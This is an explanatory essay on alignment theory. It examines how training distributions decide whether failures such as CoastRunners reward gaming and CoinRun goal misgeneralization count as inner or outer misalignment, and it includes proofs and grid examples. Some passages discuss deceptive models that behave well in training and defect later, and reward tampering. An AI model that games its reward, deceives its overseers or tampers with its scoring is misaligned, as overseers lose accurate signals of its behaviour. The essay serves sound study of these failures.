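# How the choice of training distribution decides whether an alignment failure counts as inner or outer

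## Rewards, training distributions and the two kinds of misalignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers commonly divide misalignment into two kinds. In outer misalignment, the designers trained the system on an objective that does not match what they want. In inner misalignment, the objective was right but the trained system pursues a different one. This distinction suggests fixing an outer failure by rewriting the objective and an inner failure by changing what the system learns from it.

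Many alignment failures are not clearly inner or outer under these definitions, because training applies an objective only to the situations that come up in training. When a failure appears elsewhere, its label depends on what one assumes about the objective there and on which situations one counts as part of training.

### Policies, rewards and distributions

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, not from rules that programmers write by hand. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and outputs an action. For example, a chess program's policy takes a board position and returns a move, and a chatbot's policy takes a conversation and returns a reply.

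Most of this debate takes place in reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the actions chosen by a network called the policy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) writes this function as $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$. It takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. For a program that walks through mazes, it might return 1 for reaching a door and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm runs the policy, collects the scores and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search through possible policies for one that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Designers can write the reward function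 by hand, or they can train a second network to predict how a human would rate behaviour and use its predictions as the reward.

The scores come from the situations that occur in training. The training distribution is the collection of those situations, together with how often each occurs. If a generator gives mazes a red door 99 times in 100 and a blue door once, those proportions are part of the training distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of situations that can occur under it, however rarely, so mazes with blue doors are in the support here. They would be outside it if the generator only made mazes with red doors.

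The deployment distribution describes which situations the finished system meets and how often. If the maze program goes to a customer whose doors are nearly all blue, the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, a difference that machine learning researchers call distribution shift. Some shifts only change how often situations occur, as when blue doors go from rare to common. Others introduce situations outside the training distribution's support, where the policy has to act without ever having been scored on anything similar.

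All this assumes that training ends before use begins. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes that assumption explicitly, for simplicity, since a system could also keep learning while people use it. In that case there is still a boundary between training and use, but it moves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that never stops learning, and counts everything it has experienced up to a given moment as its training data at that moment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who helped coin the terms inner and outer alignment, argued similarly on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He described each new data point as a small deployment, because the system must act on it before it can be corrected. In his view, continued training adds a way to catch mistakes but doesn't change the problem of generalizing to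 the new case.

### Where the split came from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the distinction for a special kind of system. They worried that training might produce a network that itself runs an optimization, searching through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some criterion represented inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta", and the training process that produces it the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion that training uses, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the network's own search uses. It is whatever training happened to find that performed well, and no programmer writes it down.

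In this scheme, the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The first gap is called outer because it lies between the machine learning system and the people outside it, and the second is called inner because it lies within the system.

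Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching something red agrees with it on every training maze. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned the base objective walks to the blue door, while an agent that learned the alternative walks just as skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, and the danger they see is that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

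Many trained systems cannot have an inner alignment problem under a strict reading of the 2019 definition. An image classifier that does no internal search has no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare such systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but does not optimize anything. They classify a system as an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by how it behaves. This makes the definition precise but hard to apply, because observing an agent's behavior is much easier than finding a search procedure in its weights.

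Shah and colleagues later dropped the requirement of internal search and defined goal misgeneralization by behaviour. It occurs when a system receives correct feedback in training, stays competent in new situations, and there behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal. The network need not represent that goal internally. To connect this definition with the older vocabulary, they borrowed a scheme of three objectives: the ideal objective that the designers intend, the design objective that they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, which they equate with specification gaming, the exploitation of a flawed objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives, which they equate with goal misgeneralization. Under this scheme,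 mesa-optimization is one way for goal misgeneralization to happen.

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, hold that it is distinct from mesa-optimization, because an agent can misgeneralize without any internal search, and a mesa-optimizer with exactly the right objective can still pursue it by means that nobody wants. They accept that a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization would make goal misgeneralization equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization. Hubinger reserved the term "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers when he restated the definitions in 2020.

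Usage of these terms is still unsettled. Bengio and colleagues define goal misspecification as training on an objective that fails to capture the designers' intentions, and say it is "also known as" an outer alignment failure. They describe goal misgeneralization more cautiously, as "related to" inner misalignment. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, places the inner alignment problem under goal misgeneralization without that caution, and defines it as the problem of getting a system trained on a perfectly specified reward to learn the intended objective rather than a correlated proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains misalignment in terms of goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. It illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making their answers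 more accurate.

The wide, behavioural sense is more practical because an observer can check it from outside. In both senses it is hard to say where the boundary between inner and outer misalignment lies, because training does not distinguish the red door from the red object, whether or not the agent searches.

### A boat and a coin

Some failures are easy to classify. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people would say the point is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its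 laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps because a reward given only at the finish is hard to learn from. Shaping is safe when it is potential-based. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, this means the extra reward always equals the change in some fixed value assigned to each position, so a trip that ends where it began gives no net extra reward. Targets that reappear break this condition because the agent is rewarded again on each lap of the lagoon. Circling therefore became the best available policy under the reward, and a more capable learner would have circled too.

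It is hard to dispute that this was outer misalignment, because the boat circled during training and the reward function gave it a high score for doing so. We don't have to guess what the reward would have been in a situation that never came up.

The usual example of inner misalignment comes from another video game, CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

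Langosco and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for telling the cases apart. When the reward is misspecified, the system behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on the reward function. When the goal misgeneralizes, the system scores poorly because it pursues something the function does not reward. The boat scored more points than the human players, while the CoinRun agent failed to collect the 10 points available in its level. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system can have both faults, if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalizes badly.

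### Incompetence and wrong goals

A system can fail in a new situation without pursuing any goal, and this kind of failure belongs in a separate category. Shah and colleagues show the difference with a single agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each mistake. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it.

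The agent then faced two separate changes. When its view of the world was flipped vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When the expert was replaced with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards. This is a goal failure, and it was the worse of the two because idling or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert led to a strongly negative total.

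To call something a goal failure, Shah and colleagues require two things of the system in the new situation. It must have the capabilities that the intended goal calls for, and its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch, and they describe this test as provisional. Langosco and colleagues do not require that the system could have carried out the intended task. They ask whether a record of its behaviour, a trajectory $\tau$, looks more like the work of something that pursues a goal (an "agent") or of something that merely follows a fixed rule (a "device"). They compute two probabilities:

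$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over reward functions $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and the right-hand sum over possible fixed rules $d$. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each candidate. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories there.

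The test worked as intended in a small grid world. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training after the goal had moved, and its calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another got stuck when its starting position changed, and its probability was about 0.07. But the grid world had only four possible actions and a short list of possible goals. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful set of prior weights is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For a large neural network, telling incompetence from a wrong goal is therefore a matter of judgement.

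The distinction still matters because the same improvement can reduce one failure and worsen the other. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. Better predictions would probably make the system more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, they could also worsen the goal failure, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

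When a competent system does the wrong thing, the rule of thumb is that the failure is outer if the system scores well on its reward and inner if it scores badly. Applying the rule requires a score for the situation in which the failure happens. CoinRun has one, because the game's code rewards reaching the coin wherever it lies, so an agent that runs past a moved coin to the right-hand end scores badly. But the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so a reward for reaching that end would have given the same points. Under that reward, the same behaviour would score well, and the fault would lie with the designers' choice of objective. If a reward affects a system only through the situations that occur in training, what decides whether this failure is inner or outer?

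## Why rewards for unseen situations leave no trace in the trained model

Two reward functions that give the same scores during training produce the same trained system, however much they differ in situations that never come up in training. This is easy to see from the formula behind many reinforcement learning methods, and a short proof extends the result to nearly any method that learns from sampled experience.

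### How a score changes the weights

A policy network contains many adjustable numbers, its weights, which the symbol $\theta$ stands for collectively. In a situation $s$, the network chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Training looks for weights with a high $J(\theta)$, the total reward that the policy collects on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the direction in which to move the weights as

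$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s} d_\theta(s) \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q_\theta(s,a)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The two sums average over situations $s$ and actions $a$, weighting each situation by how often the policy itself meets it, $d_\theta(s)$, and each action by how often the policy chooses it. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the change in the weights that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the average total reward the policy collects after taking $a$ in $s$. Each term therefore changes the weights to make an action more likely, and the change is larger when more reward follows that action.

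The reward enters the formula only through the numerical value of $Q$. The formula contains no derivative of the reward function or the environment, so the method also works with physical robots and non-differentiable simulators. A situation that the policy never encounters has no weight in the average, so its reward drops out of the formula.

Since nobody knows $Q$ exactly, the algorithm has to estimate it from experience. REINFORCE, a classic method from 1992, does this with the rewards of a single episode. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes its estimate for an episode of $T$ steps as

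$$\hat g = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\; \hat G_t\, \gamma^t, \qquad \hat G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\, r_T$$

$S_t$ and $A_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\hat G_t$ is the reward the agent actually collected from step $t$ onwards. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) describes the method as a loop that samples an episode with the current policy, computes the estimate $\hat g^n$, and updates the weights by $\theta^{n+1} = \theta^n + \alpha^n \hat g^n$, where $\alpha^n$ is the step size.

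### The proof

Suppose we run the same training program twice, once with reward function $R_1$ and once with $R_2$. Both runs use the same random seed $\omega$, the number from which the program generates all its random choices, including the initial weights, the layout of each level and the action the policy picks at each step. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ agree on every transition (a situation, an action and the situation that follows) that the run with $R_1$ samples, we claim that the two runs have identical weights after every update.

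Before any update the claim holds, because the initial weights depend only on the seed. Now suppose that it holds after $n$ updates. The two runs then have the same policy and draw the same random numbers, so they play the same next episode. $R_1$ and $R_2$ agree on the transitions in that episode, so every reward is the same, and so are every $\hat G_t$ and the estimate $\hat g$. Adding the same step to the same weights gives the same new weights, and the claim holds after $n+1$ updates. By induction it holds to the end of training, after $N$ updates:

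$$\theta^N(R_1, \omega) = \theta^N(R_2, \omega)$$

The argument extends from REINFORCE to modern methods, which carry more than the policy's weights from one update to the next. They may keep running averages, a store of past experience, or a critic, which is a second network that estimates future reward. The same induction works once the claim covers everything the program keeps.

A critic assigns values to situations that never came up in training by extrapolating from sampled rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent's critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The game's code rewards reaching a coin anywhere in the level, but the rewards for coins elsewhere had never affected the critic.

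Real training runs are rarely repeatable to the last digit, partly because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order. A version of the result in terms of probabilities deals with this. Suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ agree on every transition that can occur in training, under any policy that the program might produce along the way. The claim then holds for every seed, with hardware noise as one more random draw. So for any set $B$ of possible trained models,

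$$P(\theta^N \in B \mid R_1) = P(\theta^N \in B \mid R_2)$$

How often a situation occurs affects which models training is likely to produce, but the condition on $R_1$ and $R_2$ depends only on whether the situation can occur.

A related result comes from research on reward learning, which tries to recover a reward function from data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data can leave parts of that function undetermined. Someone who saw every possible training episode along with its exact total reward still could not detect a kind of potential-based shaping, in which extra rewards cancel out over a whole episode. They would also learn nothing about rewards on transitions that no training episode can reach.

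Theorists often set such transitions aside. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that every state is reachable and notes that any unreachable states can be removed. This is harmless in a theory of one fixed environment, but less so if the system later moves to another environment, where it may encounter the removed states.

A trained system uses the same weights in every situation, so the rewards it received in training shape its behaviour even in unfamiliar ones. The rewards it would have received in those situations have no effect, but the proof does not imply that it acts at random there.

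### A coin in a 3 by 3 grid

A small example shows how one agent's failure can count as both inner and outer. An agent starts at the bottom left of a 3 by 3 grid and makes two moves per episode, each up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The designers want the agent to reach a coin, which in training is always at the bottom right, two moves away.

One reward function, the coin rule, gives 10 points for stepping onto the coin. Another, the corner rule, gives 10 points for stepping onto the bottom-right square. A situation consists of the agent's square and the coin's square, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 of them. When the coin is in any of the eight other squares, the rules disagree if the agent is on the coin or in the bottom-right square, which makes 16 situations. In training the coin is always in the bottom-right square, so none of the 16 comes up, and both rules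 produce the same agent.

A policy with two weights, $u$ and $v$, is small enough to train by hand. Each move's preference is $u$ if the move brings the agent closer to the coin, plus $2v$ if it brings the agent closer to the bottom-right corner. The factor of 2 makes the policy respond more strongly to the corner than to the coin. The probability of each move is proportional to $e$ raised to its preference. Both weights start at zero, so all four moves start with probability 1/4, and the agent goes right twice in one episode out of 16 on average. All other episodes earn no reward, so $\hat G_t = 0$ and the weights don't change.

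In the first successful episode, with no discounting, $\hat G_t$ is 10 at both steps. Of the four moves, only moving right brought the agent closer to the coin, so the gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to $u$ is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 at each step. The gradient with respect to $v$ is 2 − 2/4 = 3/2. Summed over the two steps, the gradient estimate is 2 × 10 × 3/4 = 15 for $u$ and 2 × 10 × 3/2 = 30 for $v$. A step size of 0.1 gives $u = 1.5$ and $v = 3$. All these numbers are the same under both rules.

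The designers then deploy the agent with the coin at the top left. From the start, moving up brings it closer to the coin and has a preference of 1.5, while moving right brings it closer to the corner and has a preference of 6. The other two moves have a preference of 0. The agent therefore moves right with probability $e^6/(e^6 + e^{1.5} + 2) \approx 0.98$. It moves right again with almost the same probability, so it ends up at the bottom right in about 96 percent of episodes. More training with the coin in its usual place would not help, because every move towards the coin in training is also a move towards the corner, so $v$ always grows twice as fast as $u$.

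This agent scores 0 points in deployment under the coin rule, so by the rule of thumb from the previous section the failure is inner. It scores 10 points under the corner rule, so the failure is outer. The agent's weights and behaviour are the same in both cases.

If the network had responded twice as strongly to the coin as to the corner, then by the same arithmetic the agent would have gone up to the moved coin in about 96 percent of episodes. Training under either rule would also have produced that agent. The two agents differ because of inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

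Large networks have such preferences too, though nobody sets them by hand. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although its training rewards had never distinguished colour from shape.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on ways to define the two terms, argues that when a policy stops learning before the test, its misbehaviour depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalizes, not on how anyone evaluates the reward function in the test environment. One could still label the failure inner or outer according to the reward code, since the designers did write one rule rather than the other, but the label would then rest on a fact that played no part in producing the agent.

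### Many solutions that fit the same training

Machine learning researchers call problems like the one in the grid underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution.

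Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. In the standard model, however, about 30 percent of the population is infected at once at the peak of the longer illness, compared with less than 5 percent for the shorter one. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started.

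They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones. Changing the seed, which nobody would count as part of the objective, altered behaviour on unfamiliar images, while changing only the rewards for unfamiliar situations cannot.

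D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. Their example of structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photographs, so the best possible predictor on that data would use the marks, and we would not expect retraining with a new seed to remove the fault. The grid is underspecified, because a policy that seeks the coin earns just as much in training as one that seeks the corner.

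CoinRun is also underspecified in this sense, but the agent's wrong behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Differences between seeds are good evidence of underspecification, but agreement between them doesn't show that the training data determined the behaviour, because seeds that share a network design and a training method can also share a bias. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization was unavoidable in their CoinRun and maze environments if the learner's inductive biases did not match the intended behaviour.

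A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why this can fail. Representational unidentifiability is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would call for different behaviour in another environment.

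Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The reward may be only at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through when y lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can help distinguish these possibilities, while watching the agent for longer in the same maze cannot. In one rearranged maze, the agent went to y when x was at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which showed how it valued y relative to x.

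An observer who can redesign the environment at will can recover the reward function, up to harmless rescaling, from a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But in simulated 10 by 10 mazes with a top reward of 10, the best inference from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on average on its worst square.

The coin rule and the corner rule are what Amin and Singh call experimentally unidentifiable as long as the coin stays in the same place. A layout with the coin elsewhere would tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues draw the same parallel and attribute goal misgeneralization to agents encountering the distinguishing situations only at test time. The parallel is not exact, because Amin and Singh's observer is trying to infer a reward function, while a trained policy need not represent one.

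Skalse and colleagues add that even a reward function recovered perfectly from one environment may fail in another. If the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned function's values in the second depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias. A change in transition probabilities alone can also cause failure. Suppose that an action leads to square A half the time and to square B half the time, and that the learner knows only the average reward, 5. The two squares might be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0, or 100 and −90. If the action always leads to A in deployment, the average doesn't determine the action's value there, even though training visited A many times. $Q$ is this kind of average, so the expected policy gradient is the same in all three cases.

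### Where the argument breaks down

The proof assumes that the reward function influences the system only through the scores it gives to sampled transitions, which is true of most policies but not of every system.

A planner with the reward function built in is the clearest exception. It simulates sequences of actions, applies the reward function to the results and takes the best sequence. Chess programs that search ahead and score finished games by the rules work this way. In the grid, such a planner could try every pair of moves. With the moved coin, it would go up twice under the coin rule and right twice under the corner rule, even though the coin never moved in training. Rewards for unseen situations then determine behaviour directly, and if the planner goes to the wrong corner under the corner rule, the failure is clearly outer. Many planners instead use a reward model learned from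 training scores, and the proof applies to that model as it does to a policy.

Designers can also score situations that the agent never visited, for example by altering recorded experience. They might reflect the grid along its diagonal, so that the coin at the bottom right appears at the top left and two moves right become two moves up. If they copy the original 10 points onto the reflected episode, training is still identical under the two rules. If they recompute the reward for the reflected episode, the coin rule returns 10 and the corner rule returns 0, so the trained agents can differ.

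Shah and colleagues count as training data every input used to calculate the loss and gradients, whether or not the agent ever visited it. The proof still holds under this definition, with "visited" changed to "scored during an update". If developers train several models and keep the one with the highest reward in some new test situation, the rewards in that situation also influence the final model.

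A third exception is a system that can read its objective. If the agent's input includes the text of the reward rule, or if the agent can inspect the code that implements it, the coin rule and the corner rule produce different inputs from the start, so the induction fails at its first step. An agent that understood the sentence "the coin is worth 10 points wherever it lies" could go to a moved coin without having trained on one.

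Understanding the objective would not guarantee that the agent pursues it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, each with exactly two unknown variables. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values and then gave the answer. The prompt also told the model to give the value of the expression once all the variables were known. When an expression contained no variables, the model still asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?" Current models probably follow such an instruction more reliably, but Gopher followed the pattern in the examples even though the instruction was in its prompt.

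Exploration also limits the proof, because which situations go unseen depends on what the agent happens to do. Suppose the designers keep the coin at the bottom right but add a reward of 100 points for the top-left square. The agent can reach that square in training, so the guarantee about probabilities no longer applies. At first, two moves up and two moves right are equally likely, at 1 in 16 each. In half of all runs, the agent goes right twice before it ever goes up twice. Once it has reached the coin this way, the chance of going up twice in an episode falls to about 1 in 6.5 million, so a run of ordinary length would end with exactly the same weights as it would without the 100-point reward.

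Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in states an optimal policy could reach but never visits can't be raised without limit if the policy is to stay optimal, because a large enough reward there would make visiting them the better choice. Training, however, changes a policy only through rewards it has found, so a large reward that an optimal policy would collect may have no effect on a trained one.

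Exploration can also expose a reward long after training begins. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that never stopped learning and earned reward by chopping down trees in a grid world. The more trees were standing, the faster new ones grew. At first the agent was clumsy and usually had ten trees around it. As it improved, it chopped down nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing.

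A second reward function could also penalize chopping the last tree. As long as no copy of the environment runs down to its last tree, both functions produce identical updates, so the penalty has no effect on what the agent learns. The penalty begins to matter only once the agent is good enough at chopping to use up the trees. In a variant where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still chopped them all down and could not recover.

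## The view that the objective covers every situation, seen or unseen

A reward function can define rewards for situations that never came up in training, even though those rewards have no effect on the trained policy. CoinRun's code, for example, assigns a reward in every level the game can generate, including levels no agent ever played. On one view of the boundary between inner and outer misalignment, the objective is a rule with a value in every situation, so we can ask whether the rule is right without asking which situations came up in training.

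### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

The ideal, design and revealed objectives that Shah and colleagues use suit this view well. They took the scheme from Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, who nicknamed them the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. According to Analytics India Magazine, the DeepMind team called them specifications and explained the problem through the story of King Midas.

On this view, designers can compare an objective with what they want before training an agent. In the 3 by 3 grid from the previous section, they want the agent to reach the coin wherever it lies. The coin rule rewards exactly that in all 81 situations. The corner rule gives the wrong reward in 16 of them, so it is a bad objective even if no agent ever encounters those 16. Comparing the objective with behaviour does require a trained agent. The agent that heads for the bottom-right square after the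 coin has moved breaks the coin rule but follows the corner rule.

Shah and colleagues change one part of this scheme by defining a system's goals relative to a setting, as whatever tasks it performs well there, so a system has no single revealed objective. In training, the grid agent's behaviour fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the corner". Once the coin moves, the behaviour fits only "reach the corner". The agent's behaviour therefore departs from the coin rule in deployment, whereas the corner rule differed from what the designers wanted before training began.

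Richard Ngo, lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describes a similar test in an essay on the two terms. Under this test, a competent policy's failure is outer if the original reward function scores the behaviour highly and inner if it doesn't. Langosco and colleagues offer a similar rule of thumb, but Ngo adds two refinements.

Ngo counts a low-scoring policy as inner misaligned only if its behaviour is also undesirable. Without that second condition, an agent that ignored a badly written reward and did what people wanted would count as misaligned. He also sets aside reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its score is computed. Such a system could score highly on the corrupted reward function and badly on the original, so the test would classify the failure as outer misalignment under the first and inner misalignment under the second.

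### What the written rule predicts

If the designers go on to train in other levels, it matters whether the code contained the coin rule or the corner rule, even though both produced the same agent. This is one reply to a possible objection that the label depends on rewards nobody ever gave.

Suppose training starts again from $u = v = 0$, but with the coin at the top left in some levels. Here $u$ is the policy's weight for moving towards the coin and $v$ is its weight for moving towards the corner. In a successful episode with the coin at the bottom right, the policy moves right twice whether it is following the coin or the corner, and the episode contributes 15 to the gradient for $u$ and 30 to the gradient for $v$, as before.

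With the coin at the top left, the two rules reward different episodes. Under the coin rule, success means moving up twice, which brings the agent closer to the coin but not to the corner, so the episode contributes 15 for $u$ and −15 for $v$. Under the corner rule, success means moving right twice, away from the coin, so the episode contributes −7.5 for $u$ and 30 for $v$.

| Rule in the code | Gradient for $u$ (coin) | Gradient for $v$ (corner) |
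|---|---|---|
| Coin rule | 15 + 15 = 30 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Corner rule | 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

Every further success with the coin at the top left lowers $v$ under the coin rule and raises it under the corner rule. More varied levels therefore teach the agent to seek the coin if the code contains the coin rule, and strengthen its habit of going to the corner if the code contains the corner rule. Calling the failure inner implies that better training levels will help even if the reward stays the same, while calling it outer implies that they won't help until somebody rewrites the reward. So the label helps predict how the next agent will behave, but it doesn't explain what produced this one.

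The prediction is also rough. In the discussion of John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), one participant pointed out that good training data can be harder to find than another good objective that is easier to learn. In that case, designers might fix an inner failure by changing the objective.

The same participant also argued that after an outer failure, training generally cannot produce an aligned model. His example was the maze with red doors, with the reward given for reaching red objects. But by the proof in the previous section, that reward is as likely to produce an agent that seeks doors as a reward for reaching doors is, so a wrong reward can produce an aligned agent by luck.

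### Hubinger's definition

Hubinger gave this view its most careful statement in 2020. He counted an objective function $r$ as outer aligned if every model that does as well as possible on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of the objective that its behaviour reveals would never lead to actions that people judge bad. In symbols that are not Hubinger's own,

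$$r \text{ is outer aligned} \iff \Pi^*(r, X) \subseteq A$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs on which we judge the models, $\Pi^*(r, X)$ is the set of models that do as well as $r$ allows on every input in $X$, and $A$ is the set of intent-aligned models.

The definition assumes infinite data so that it does not depend on inductive bias. If $X$ contained only the nine situations in which the coin is at the bottom right, a model that always heads for the corner would belong to $\Pi^*$ under the coin rule. The coin rule would then fail the test, although it is exactly what the designers want. If $X$ contains all 81 situations, the corner-seeking model is no longer optimal under the coin rule, so the coin rule passes. The model is still optimal under the corner rule, so that rule fails. Hubinger's example of an outer failure is a model trained to maximize the number of paperclips, which no amount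 of data would make a good objective.

This scheme treats failures of generalization separately. An outer-aligned objective yields an intent-aligned model only if the model is also "objective robust", meaning that the objective inferred from its behaviour matches the one it was trained on. Even then, we can expect the model to act well only if it stays competent in new situations.

On this view, Hubinger argues, deception is never an outer failure. A deceptive model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later, so it has to misbehave on some input. If the data include every input, that misbehavior lowers its reward, and the model cannot be optimal under a good objective. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, someone objected that a model might return the correct output for every input while its computation hacked the machine it ran on. Hubinger replied that, for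 the purposes of a definition, one can count such side effects as part of the output.

### Infinite data from which distribution?

If the training distribution always places the coin at the bottom right, even infinite data from it will include no levels with the coin elsewhere. Readers of Hubinger's definition therefore asked which distribution he meant. Wentworth had already pressed him on this, since he considers getting the training environment right to be part of outer alignment.

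A participant who had talked to Hubinger said that "infinite data" meant data from training and deployment together, so that every possible input appears. Wentworth answered that this doesn't specify how much of the data comes from each. A mixture with 25 percent of its data from the training distribution would have a different optimal strategy from one with 98 percent. One could even build an infinite data set in which the share from deployment shrinks towards zero as the data grow. In the limit, the optimal policy would then be the one that is optimal on the training distribution, even though the data include infinitely many examples from deployment.

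This objection goes further than the previous section's proof, which depended only on the support of the distribution. Wentworth argues that a system optimized for its average score may give up performance on rare inputs to gain on common ones. A list of every possible input therefore doesn't determine the best system unless we also know how often each input occurs.

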